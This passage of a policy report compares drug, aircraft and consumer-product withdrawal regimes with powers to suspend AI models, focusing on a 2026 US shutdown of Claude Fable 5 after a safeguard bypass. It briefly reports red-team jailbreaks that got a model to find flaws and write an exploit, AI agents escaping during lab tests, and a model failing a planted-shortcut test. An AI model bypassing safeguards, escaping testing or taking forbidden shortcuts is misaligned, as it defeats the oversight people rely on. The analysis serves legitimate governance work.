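The FDA estimated that phenformin was causing 4 to 60 deaths a month. It expected ordinary withdrawal to take another six to twelve months, during which 10 to 700 people might die. The manufacturers argued that new warnings on the label would reduce the danger, but the secretary thought they would work too slowly.

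Corcoran held that a hazard is "imminent" if serious harm is substantially likely during the ordinary proceedings, even if there is no crisis. On this definition, whether a hazard is imminent depends partly on how long those proceedings take. A danger that would justify an emergency order when they take a year might not justify one if they took two weeks.

The suspension order gave patients 90 days to change treatment, and the few for whom phenformin's benefits outweighed its risks could still get it through a limited distribution scheme. Corcoran found both arrangements reasonable. He also held that the secretary could act on phenformin before dealing with other drugs that might be just as dangerous. By the same reasoning, a government could suspend one AI model without first reviewing every rival, though the suspension might then achieve much less.

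Margaret Heckler, then the health secretary, refused to withdraw two anti-inflammatory drugs after comparing their death rate with those of other drugs. The Health Research Group had petitioned against the two, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, in 1984. The Pink Sheet's *PHENYLBUTAZONE/OXYPHENBUTAZONE LABELING REVISIONS REQUESTED BY HECKLER* reports an FDA estimate that two blood disorders caused by the drugs killed 16 people per million users. Heckler compared this with about 20 deaths per million from allergic reactions to penicillin, and between 60 and 1,000 from phenformin. (The phenformin estimate in Corcoran's ruling was about twice as high.) She left both drugs on sale and asked for new labels that would make them a last resort. She could do so because she had death rates for drugs that society already accepted, and nobody has comparable figures for AI models.

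Phenformin appears to be the only drug suspended under this clause. In August 2025 the FDA used a similar power, under a separate law for vaccines and other biological products, to suspend the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq. The manufacturer had given no sign that it would stop distribution voluntarily, and the FDA acted a day later, according to *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. A company that expects an order has good reason to stop selling first. Morgan Lewis calls such suspensions rare but thinks the power gives the FDA great leverage in negotiations.

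### The European test of risk against benefit

European law is more explicit about weighing harm against benefit. Under Article 116 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as it stood at the end of 2020, national authorities must suspend, revoke or vary a medicine's authorisation if they consider that it is harmful, that it doesn't work, that "the risk-benefit balance is not favourable", or that its composition is not as declared.

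The article requires authorities to act but lets them choose which measure to take. Varying an authorisation might mean limiting a drug to patients with no alternative, much as a government could restrict an AI model to vetted users. Authorities can act without proof of harm. In *Case C-120/97* (Lexploria), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national authority can withdraw a medicine that "may prove to be harmful" without waiting for the opinion of the EU's expert committee.

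### Three medicines and three kinds of evidence

The American drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published the next year, 0.4% of those who took Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those who took another painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. The FDA approved a label warning in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

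The APPROVe trial supplied the missing comparison, although Merck had designed it to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. The 2,586 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, or one extra event for about every 140 years of treatment. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, about a week after learning of the result. In February 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return, but Merck never brought it back.

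Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, did return to the market. Its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because two trial patients had developed PML, a rare brain infection that is often fatal. Doctors soon identified a third case. Investigators then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found no more cases. They estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

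That risk was at least as high as the lower estimates of phenformin's death rate, although not every case of PML is fatal. But Tysabri had reduced relapses by about two-thirds in its main trial, and some patients had no other treatment that worked as well. The FDA let it return in June 2006 under a programme that required doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients to register, and staff to check patients for symptoms before each infusion. The drug was as dangerous as before, but the suspension had given investigators time to measure the risk and design a way to manage it.

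Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, was instead withdrawn because its benefit was not confirmed. The FDA approved it in 2011 on limited evidence, on condition that a second trial show that it worked. That trial, with about 1,700 women, failed in 2019. Of the women given Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company contested it, and the FDA ordered the withdrawal in April 2023.

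Withdrawing Makena took more than four times as long as the 207-day review that led to its approval, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. Congress has since given the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that, like Makena, were approved before their benefit was confirmed. The delay matters for AI because developers also release models on the expectation that their safeguards will work. If a later test shows that the safeguards fail, the reason for allowing the release no longer holds, but without a deadline the model could remain available for years while its withdrawal is argued over.

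### The grounding and return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities usually order a repair when an aircraft is unsafe. They ground the whole type only when they think it is too dangerous to fly while engineers work on the repair. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an immediate order without first holding a hearing if its head believes there is an emergency affecting air safety.

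Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping such movements and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing fixed the software. An FAA analysis at the time estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its decades in service. The second crash happened before the fix was ready.

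China grounded the MAX the day after that crash, and the EU followed a day later. The FAA at first said it saw no basis for a grounding, then acted on the third day, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two accidents. China and the EU had not waited for that evidence. The FAA's wait did little harm because it lasted only a day or two, but the earlier decision to let the MAX fly for months while Boeing worked on the software did far more.

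The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. Boeing had to show that its new software compared two sensors and could not keep overriding the pilots. Airlines had to install the software, separate some wiring, test each aircraft and train pilots in simulators. European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves and approved it two months later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

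In its original safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within seconds. The crews who died faced several alarms at once and did not respond as expected. A developer's safety case for an AI model can depend on a similar assumption, for example that staff will notice a monitor's alert and stop an agent in time. Reviewers should test such assumptions in realistic conditions, because they can be wrong even when the software works as designed.

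### American tests for dangerous consumer goods

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to stop selling a product, or to repair it, replace it or refund buyers, if it finds a "substantial product hazard". This usually means a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury because of its pattern, the number of products sold or the severity of the possible harm. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Commission's staff must prove their case.

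The hearing can take years. In 2012 the Commission's staff brought a case against Zen Magnets, whose small, powerful magnets could tear the intestines of a child who swallowed more than one. The company argued that the magnets were safe when people followed the warnings. An administrative judge largely agreed in 2016, but the Commission overruled him in 2017. Under its regulations, the Commission considers consumer misuse and whether it was foreseeable. By the same test, a ban on hacking in an AI developer's terms of service would not be a defense if many customers foreseeably ignored it.

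The Commission can act faster against an "imminently hazardous" product, meaning one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. It must ask a federal court for an order, so an independent judge examines the evidence before the company has to comply. The government used this procedure against makers of all-terrain vehicles in December 1987. The companies settled within months and agreed to stop selling new three-wheeled models, which tipped over easily.

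### What the EU AI Act requires before a withdrawal

The European Commission has the clearest existing power to remove a general-purpose AI model from a market. The process would normally begin with an evaluation. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the documents the provider has supplied are insufficient. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate EU-level risks, particularly after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Article 90* allows the panel to send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk.

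Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can demand much better access than outside testers usually get. They can request access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track their work. They could therefore check whether a classifier is running for every group of users, and find the kind of fault that Anthropic had to discover for itself.

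The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with no further condition listed. Read literally, the article sets a stricter test for reducing a risk than for withdrawing a model. A court would probably correct this by applying the EU's general principle of proportionality, under which a withdrawal needs a stronger justification than a repair. States writing a new agreement should include that requirement in the text.

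Under the article, the Commission makes requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026). Providers also have procedural rights, for which a recital to the Act (reproduced by Springlex, 2024) refers to EU market-surveillance law. That law normally gives them at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect.

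In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must have made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. The American rule on imminent hazards, by contrast, can apply to a drug company that has done nothing wrong. This difference may matter little in practice, since the Act already requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But if a new jailbreak suddenly made a model dangerous, the Commission would first have to argue that the provider had broken a rule.

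The rules set no deadline for reviewing a model's withdrawal and don't describe what a provider must show before the model can return. A provider can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. It can reopen formal proceedings if the commitments fail or the model's risks change significantly.

### How the Commission has used these powers

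The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After the summer's incidents it focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, in what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called an investigation. On 6 November it sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

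As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have asked any provider to restrict or withdraw a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that it was still gathering information in late November, when campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market. Four months is a short time compared with the medicine cases, so this inactivity is weak evidence of reluctance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Commission always starts by requesting information and that investigations could follow (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

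She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A regulator that relies on companies to report harm will act late if the companies don't notice it. Staffing may be another limit, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

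Whether the Act covers the incidents is also unsettled. The companies were testing models when the agents escaped, and some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty.

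The Act gives providers extra time, until August 2027, to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These older models include many above a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, such as GPT-4 and Grok-3.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | What must be true | Who must show it | Speed | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug withdrawal | Unsafe, not shown to be safe, or not shown to work | FDA brings evidence; company must establish safety or benefit | Two and a half years for Makena | New approval |
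| US drug suspension | Imminent hazard to public health | Health secretary, before a hearing | Three months from petition to order for phenformin | Expedited hearing |
| EU medicines law | Harmful, ineffective, or unfavourable balance of risk and benefit | National authority | No need to await expert opinion | Authority lifts or varies the suspension |
| US aircraft grounding | Safety emergency | FAA first, then the manufacturer | Three days after the second MAX crash | Approved repair and training |
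| US consumer goods, ordinary order | Substantial risk of injury | Commission staff | Five years for Zen Magnets | Repair or redesign |
| US consumer goods, emergency order | Imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury | Commission, in court | Months for all-terrain vehicles | Court order or settlement |
| EU AI Act | Withdrawal "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Apparently unused | No set procedure |

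### Where a model differs from a drug

Regulators judge an approved drug's safety for a list of specific uses, but a general-purpose model has no such list. The same model may help a student with an essay in one product and run unsupervised on a company's network in another. A finding that "the model is unsafe" would therefore be too vague to act on. Reviewers should judge each product separately, and may withdraw one and leave another available.

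Counting harm works badly when the harm is rare and extreme. APPROVe needed only 72 events to reveal Vioxx's danger, but a government can't wait for 72 catastrophes before withdrawing a model. Suppose a hypothetical model's public service has a 0.5% chance each month of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. A review will take nine months, and suspending the service would remove only 20% of the danger, because attackers would use other models. Suspension during the review would prevent nine expected deaths (9 × 0.005 × 1,000 × 0.2), close to the FDA's lowest estimate for phenformin. Yet even without a suspension, there would be about a 96% chance of no attack, so a suspension would probably look unnecessary in hindsight whether or not the regulator ordered one.

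Aviation has a better method for such risks. Before regulators certify an aircraft, engineers must show by analysis and testing that any failure that would cause a crash is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. They examine each component and backup, because they cannot establish a rate that low by counting crashes. Reviewers could examine a model's safeguards the same way, though less precisely. Unlike aircraft parts, those safeguards face criminals who keep looking for new jailbreaks, so a favourable finding about a model should carry an expiry date.

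Withdrawing a model also differs from withdrawing a drug because attackers can switch to another model. Patients who moved from phenformin to insulin avoided the lactic acidosis that phenformin could cause. Drug regulators seldom have to ask how much of a drug's harm would reappear through other products, so a test taken from medicines law needs an extra step to estimate this.

Developers can change a model quickly, which makes it harder to assess but easier to repair. Boeing needed 20 months to get the MAX back into service, while a developer can add a classifier in a day and apply it to every user at once. The developer can remove the classifier just as quickly, so permission to return a model to service should depend on named safeguards staying in place, and the developer should have to tell the regulator before changing them.

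Governments should be careful about borrowing the burden of proof from drug regulation. Drug companies have already shown that their products are safe enough for approval, so it is fair to ask them to do so again when new evidence raises doubts. Most AI models went on sale without any such approval, and current tests cannot certify a model as safe. If developers had to prove safety before anyone had presented evidence of danger, they would all fail, and a law that seemed to require individual decisions would withdraw every model. A better rule would require the government to raise a serious and specific concern first. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards address the concern, since it has the records and controls the service.

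### Seven tests for a deployed model

A government could base its decision on the following tests. The first five apply to a withdrawal, the sixth only to an emergency suspension, and the last should accompany any order.

1. **A specific danger.** The government names a severe harm, the version of the model that could contribute to it, and who could use that version.
2. **A substantiated concern.** Evidence about that model gives serious grounds to expect the harm. Results from a new test method count, even if the model itself has not changed.
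3. **Inadequate safeguards.** The developer has failed to show, with independent testing, that its current safeguards reduce the danger enough.
4. **A real reduction in risk.** Ending access would remove a substantial part of the danger, allowing for rival models and downloaded copies.
5. **No adequate milder measure.** A restriction or repair would not reduce the danger enough, and the remaining danger outweighs what users would lose.
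6. **Harm before the review ends.** There is a substantial likelihood of serious harm during a realistic period of ordinary review.
7. **A way back.** The order states what the developer must change or prove, and sets a date for deciding whether the model can return.

The second test could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly in the planted-shortcut experiment that OpenAI introduced after releasing the model. A regulator could treat that result as new evidence from a new method and ask OpenAI to respond. OpenAI might satisfy the third test by repeating the experiment under independent supervision with Sol's production safeguards on. If Sol then stayed within its limits, it could remain in service. If it did not, the regulator would still have to ask whether the problem affected only long autonomous tasks. If so, OpenAI could disable those tasks and keep the rest of the service running.

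DeepSeek-V3 would probably fail the fourth test no matter how dangerous it was, because people already have copies. The fourth test is harder to judge for a closed model, and the result may change when a rival releases something similar. Regulators should apply the fourth test to comparable models as a group, and the third test to each developer separately.

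## Judging the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered it offline under a law written for exports. The order kept the model offline for almost three weeks. The European Commission also has the power to withdraw AI models but has apparently never used it.

### From launch to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
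| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models without a licence; Anthropic, unable to check nationality, shuts both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
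| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the hours before the order, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported the bypass on Thursday evening. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The Irish Times' source said instead that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order. Both models were still running when the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The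 order threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

### What Amazon found and who could check it

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Most of the public evidence about how serious the bypass was comes from the same source. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

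Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker could have obtained everything in Amazon's examples from other models.

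The results don't show how well the bypass would have worked on harder targets. Testing this would require using it to look for flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic asserts that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but its post reports no such test. Anthropic's account also changed slightly between its 12 June statement, which mentioned a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and its 30 June post, which added the exploit demonstration.

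Some outside experts support Anthropic. The company shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to teiss. Moussouris's opinion is better evidence about the bypass than the number of signatures, because she had read the report.

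The government's own testers may have agreed with her. Anthropic, the only public source for their findings, says researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department shut down a model over safeguards that its own specialists later rated highly.

### What the government disclosed

In his letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no factual basis for the restrictions. Officials and unnamed sources offered reasons elsewhere, but those reasons differed.

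David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The regulation cited in the letter concerns foreign military intelligence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it.

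These reasons call for different measures. A better filter would fix a jailbreak of Fable 5. The jailbreak gave no reason to cut off Mythos 5, since the vetted partners using it already had a version with fewer safeguards. If federal systems were too weak, a shutdown would give officials time to repair them, but an order aimed only at foreigners would leave American criminals free to attack. If the danger was foreign espionage, officials needed to explain why the ban included close allies.

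Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other available models had the same abilities. They offered to hold a classified session if necessary. No reply appears to be public.

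Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said at a hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

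The government has publicly offered only assertions by officials, though it may have had good evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic has at least named the models it tested and reported the results. On the public record, Anthropic has the stronger factual case, though nobody outside has shown what the bypass could do at its worst.

### Whether officials were right to act first

On 12 June officials could not have known how far the bypass went. Anthropic itself had described the underlying model as more effective at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other, and had said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An unnecessary shutdown would leave users with an older model for a few days, but a delay might let someone attack a hospital or a bank. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened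 if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, backed the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to Steptoe.

This argument supports a short suspension while experts examine the report, but it weakens as they have more time to do so. Checking whether GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 could produce the same results should have taken days at most, and Anthropic said on the first evening that it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 could. By the second week, officials needed either a contrary result or some other reason to continue the suspension.

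Anthropic's main objection was that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product used by so many people. The company argued that applying that standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because narrow jailbreaks work against every model. The UK's AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. An administration official answered that other models did not reach Mythos's level of ability, so their jailbreaks mattered less. That distinction would be sound if the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities, but Anthropic denied that it did.

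Other critics objected to the improvised process. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) pointed to a suspicion that senior officials were choosing favourites. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection, but his denial would have been easier to believe if the government had applied a published standard to all developers.

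### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

That figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 resists new ones. Even with that technique, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic also monitors use so that it can stop persistent attackers.

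The drawback is that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. It says the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and that Fable 5 had an unusually wide margin from the start. The company believes Amazon's technique reached requests within this margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. If so, the repair mostly blocks the kind of work that defenders do every day.

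Users still get an answer from Opus 4.8 when the classifier blocks a request. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, days after the model returned, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and refusals on basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at separating misuse from legitimate requests. Even so, the repair burdened users far less than keeping the whole model offline would have.

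### A proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because the industry had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed one when it announced Fable 5's return, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. **Capability gain.** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
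2. **Breadth.** For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
3. **Ease of weaponization.** How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
4. **Discoverability.** How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

In early July, Anthropic published a fuller draft that adds up the scores and converts them into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

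On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. On Sacks's account, it would score much higher. The scale alone cannot settle which account is true, but because the score depends on what weaker models can do, the most useful experiment would be to give the same tasks to other available models. Semafor's report is relevant to the discoverability score, which is zero for a technique known only to the trusted party who reported it but would have to rise if a hostile group had already used it.

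The scale shares a weakness with the marginal-risk method, which its first question applies. A jailbreak's score falls when rival models become more dangerous. The score also falls when existing tools can already find the same flaw, which is sensible if the flaw is old and people have repaired it. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same behaviour now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

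Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The jailbreak scale is much less mature. Anthropic still called it an early draft in late November 2026, and no later version appears to exist. It also has no rule for when to take a model offline. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin adding preliminary protections immediately.

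### Who lost access, and to what

Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. For most of them the loss was probably modest, since Fable 5 was three days old and Opus 4.8 remained available. Companies whose software called Fable 5 directly had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for every such connection, including software that switches to the newest model automatically, and to check whether a substitute needed its own legal review. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that many contracts also did not provide for a shutdown of this length, which was longer than the brief outages for which suppliers give credits but too short to let customers terminate.

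Nolan quotes the member of parliament Al Carns as saying that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Nobody appears to have published a count of the losses or documented harm to a patient.

Users of Mythos 5 had a worse problem, because no available model was as good at finding flaws. Even parts of America's National Security Agency lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. Hendrix notes that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. The security experts' open letter argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". A narrower order could have let this defensive work continue.

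The shutdown also reduced trust in the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the volatility of American policy "not a win for security". The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is unclear how much of that delay the June order caused.

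### Proportion and notice

If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown removed almost none of the risk that Amazon had demonstrated, because attackers could have used other models for the same tasks. The shutdown removed much more risk if the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities, which no rival offered, but the government has not shown that the bypass did so.

The government had milder options. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. Nothing obvious prevented the department from starting with such a list two weeks earlier. For Fable 5, it could have ordered Anthropic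 to send more cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until a better classifier was ready. Suspending Fable 5 for a few days was defensible if Anthropic really had refused to repair it. Extending the suspension to Mythos 5 and every allied government was out of proportion to any danger the US government has shown.

The order was based on safeguards and nationality, not training compute. A compute cap would have applied equally to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same training compute, but the department released them on different dates and to different users.

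Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times, according to Axios' source, and the government did not object. Government testers had also taken part in the pre-release checks. Anthropic had about a day between Amazon's report and the order, and its customers had no notice. An emergency can make very short notice reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the lack of written reasons. Officials expected the models to stay offline for weeks, so they had time to send Anthropic an explanation after the shutdown.

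### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered people from every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to an expert cited by Dawn, the department had never used that power before.

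It is also doubtful that a foreigner who uses Fable 5 receives an export, because the user gets answers but not the weights. American rules treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but the department explained in 2016 that merely potential access does not count as a release.

The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the rule on foreigners inside the country doesn't cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

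Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority plausible. He suggests that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. That theory would support controls on certain answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little need to do so if existing law clearly covered such access. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

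### The terms of return

The order applied "until further notice", so House members had to ask what criteria would govern the models' return, who would decide and by when. The models came back quickly because both sides wanted a settlement and negotiated daily. If relations had been worse, or the developer smaller, the suspension could have become a withdrawal without anyone deciding on one.

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. As Spencer Fane explains, the government reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers had no say in the settlement, and the letter gives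 them no protection.

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed the executive order behind the government's voluntary inspection framework, which disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework. A developer that finds a bypass in its next model cannot tell from the order or the testimony whether reporting it will lead to a request for a repair or another shutdown.

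## Weighing risk against loss and choosing the measure

Each measure removes some risk but also takes something away from users, so the choice depends on how the risk removed compares with the loss. A measure milder than withdrawal may remove enough of a model's danger while users lose less.

### Five kinds of measure

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures developers can take when they find that a released model is dangerous. These range from limits on who can use the model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, to a full shutdown. Developers have since tried measures of nearly every kind on this list.

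A developer can limit who uses a model by blocking known abusers or admitting only approved customers. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, according to O'Brien's AP report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Such limits need reliable identity checks, which are harder when people reach the model through another company's product. Attackers can also get around the limits by using stolen accounts. *Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a company closes its model to everyone because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

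Frequency limits cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications. OpenAI sets stricter limits for suspicious accounts on GPT-6 Astra. A cap slows an attack that needs thousands of attempts, provided the developer can recognise when one person is using many accounts. It does little to stop someone who needs only one answer about a pathogen.

Limits on capabilities include filtering answers, stopping customers from fine-tuning the model and restricting how far it can act alone. Fable 5's classifiers are an example. Filters need repeated testing against new jailbreaks and checks on how much harmless work they block.

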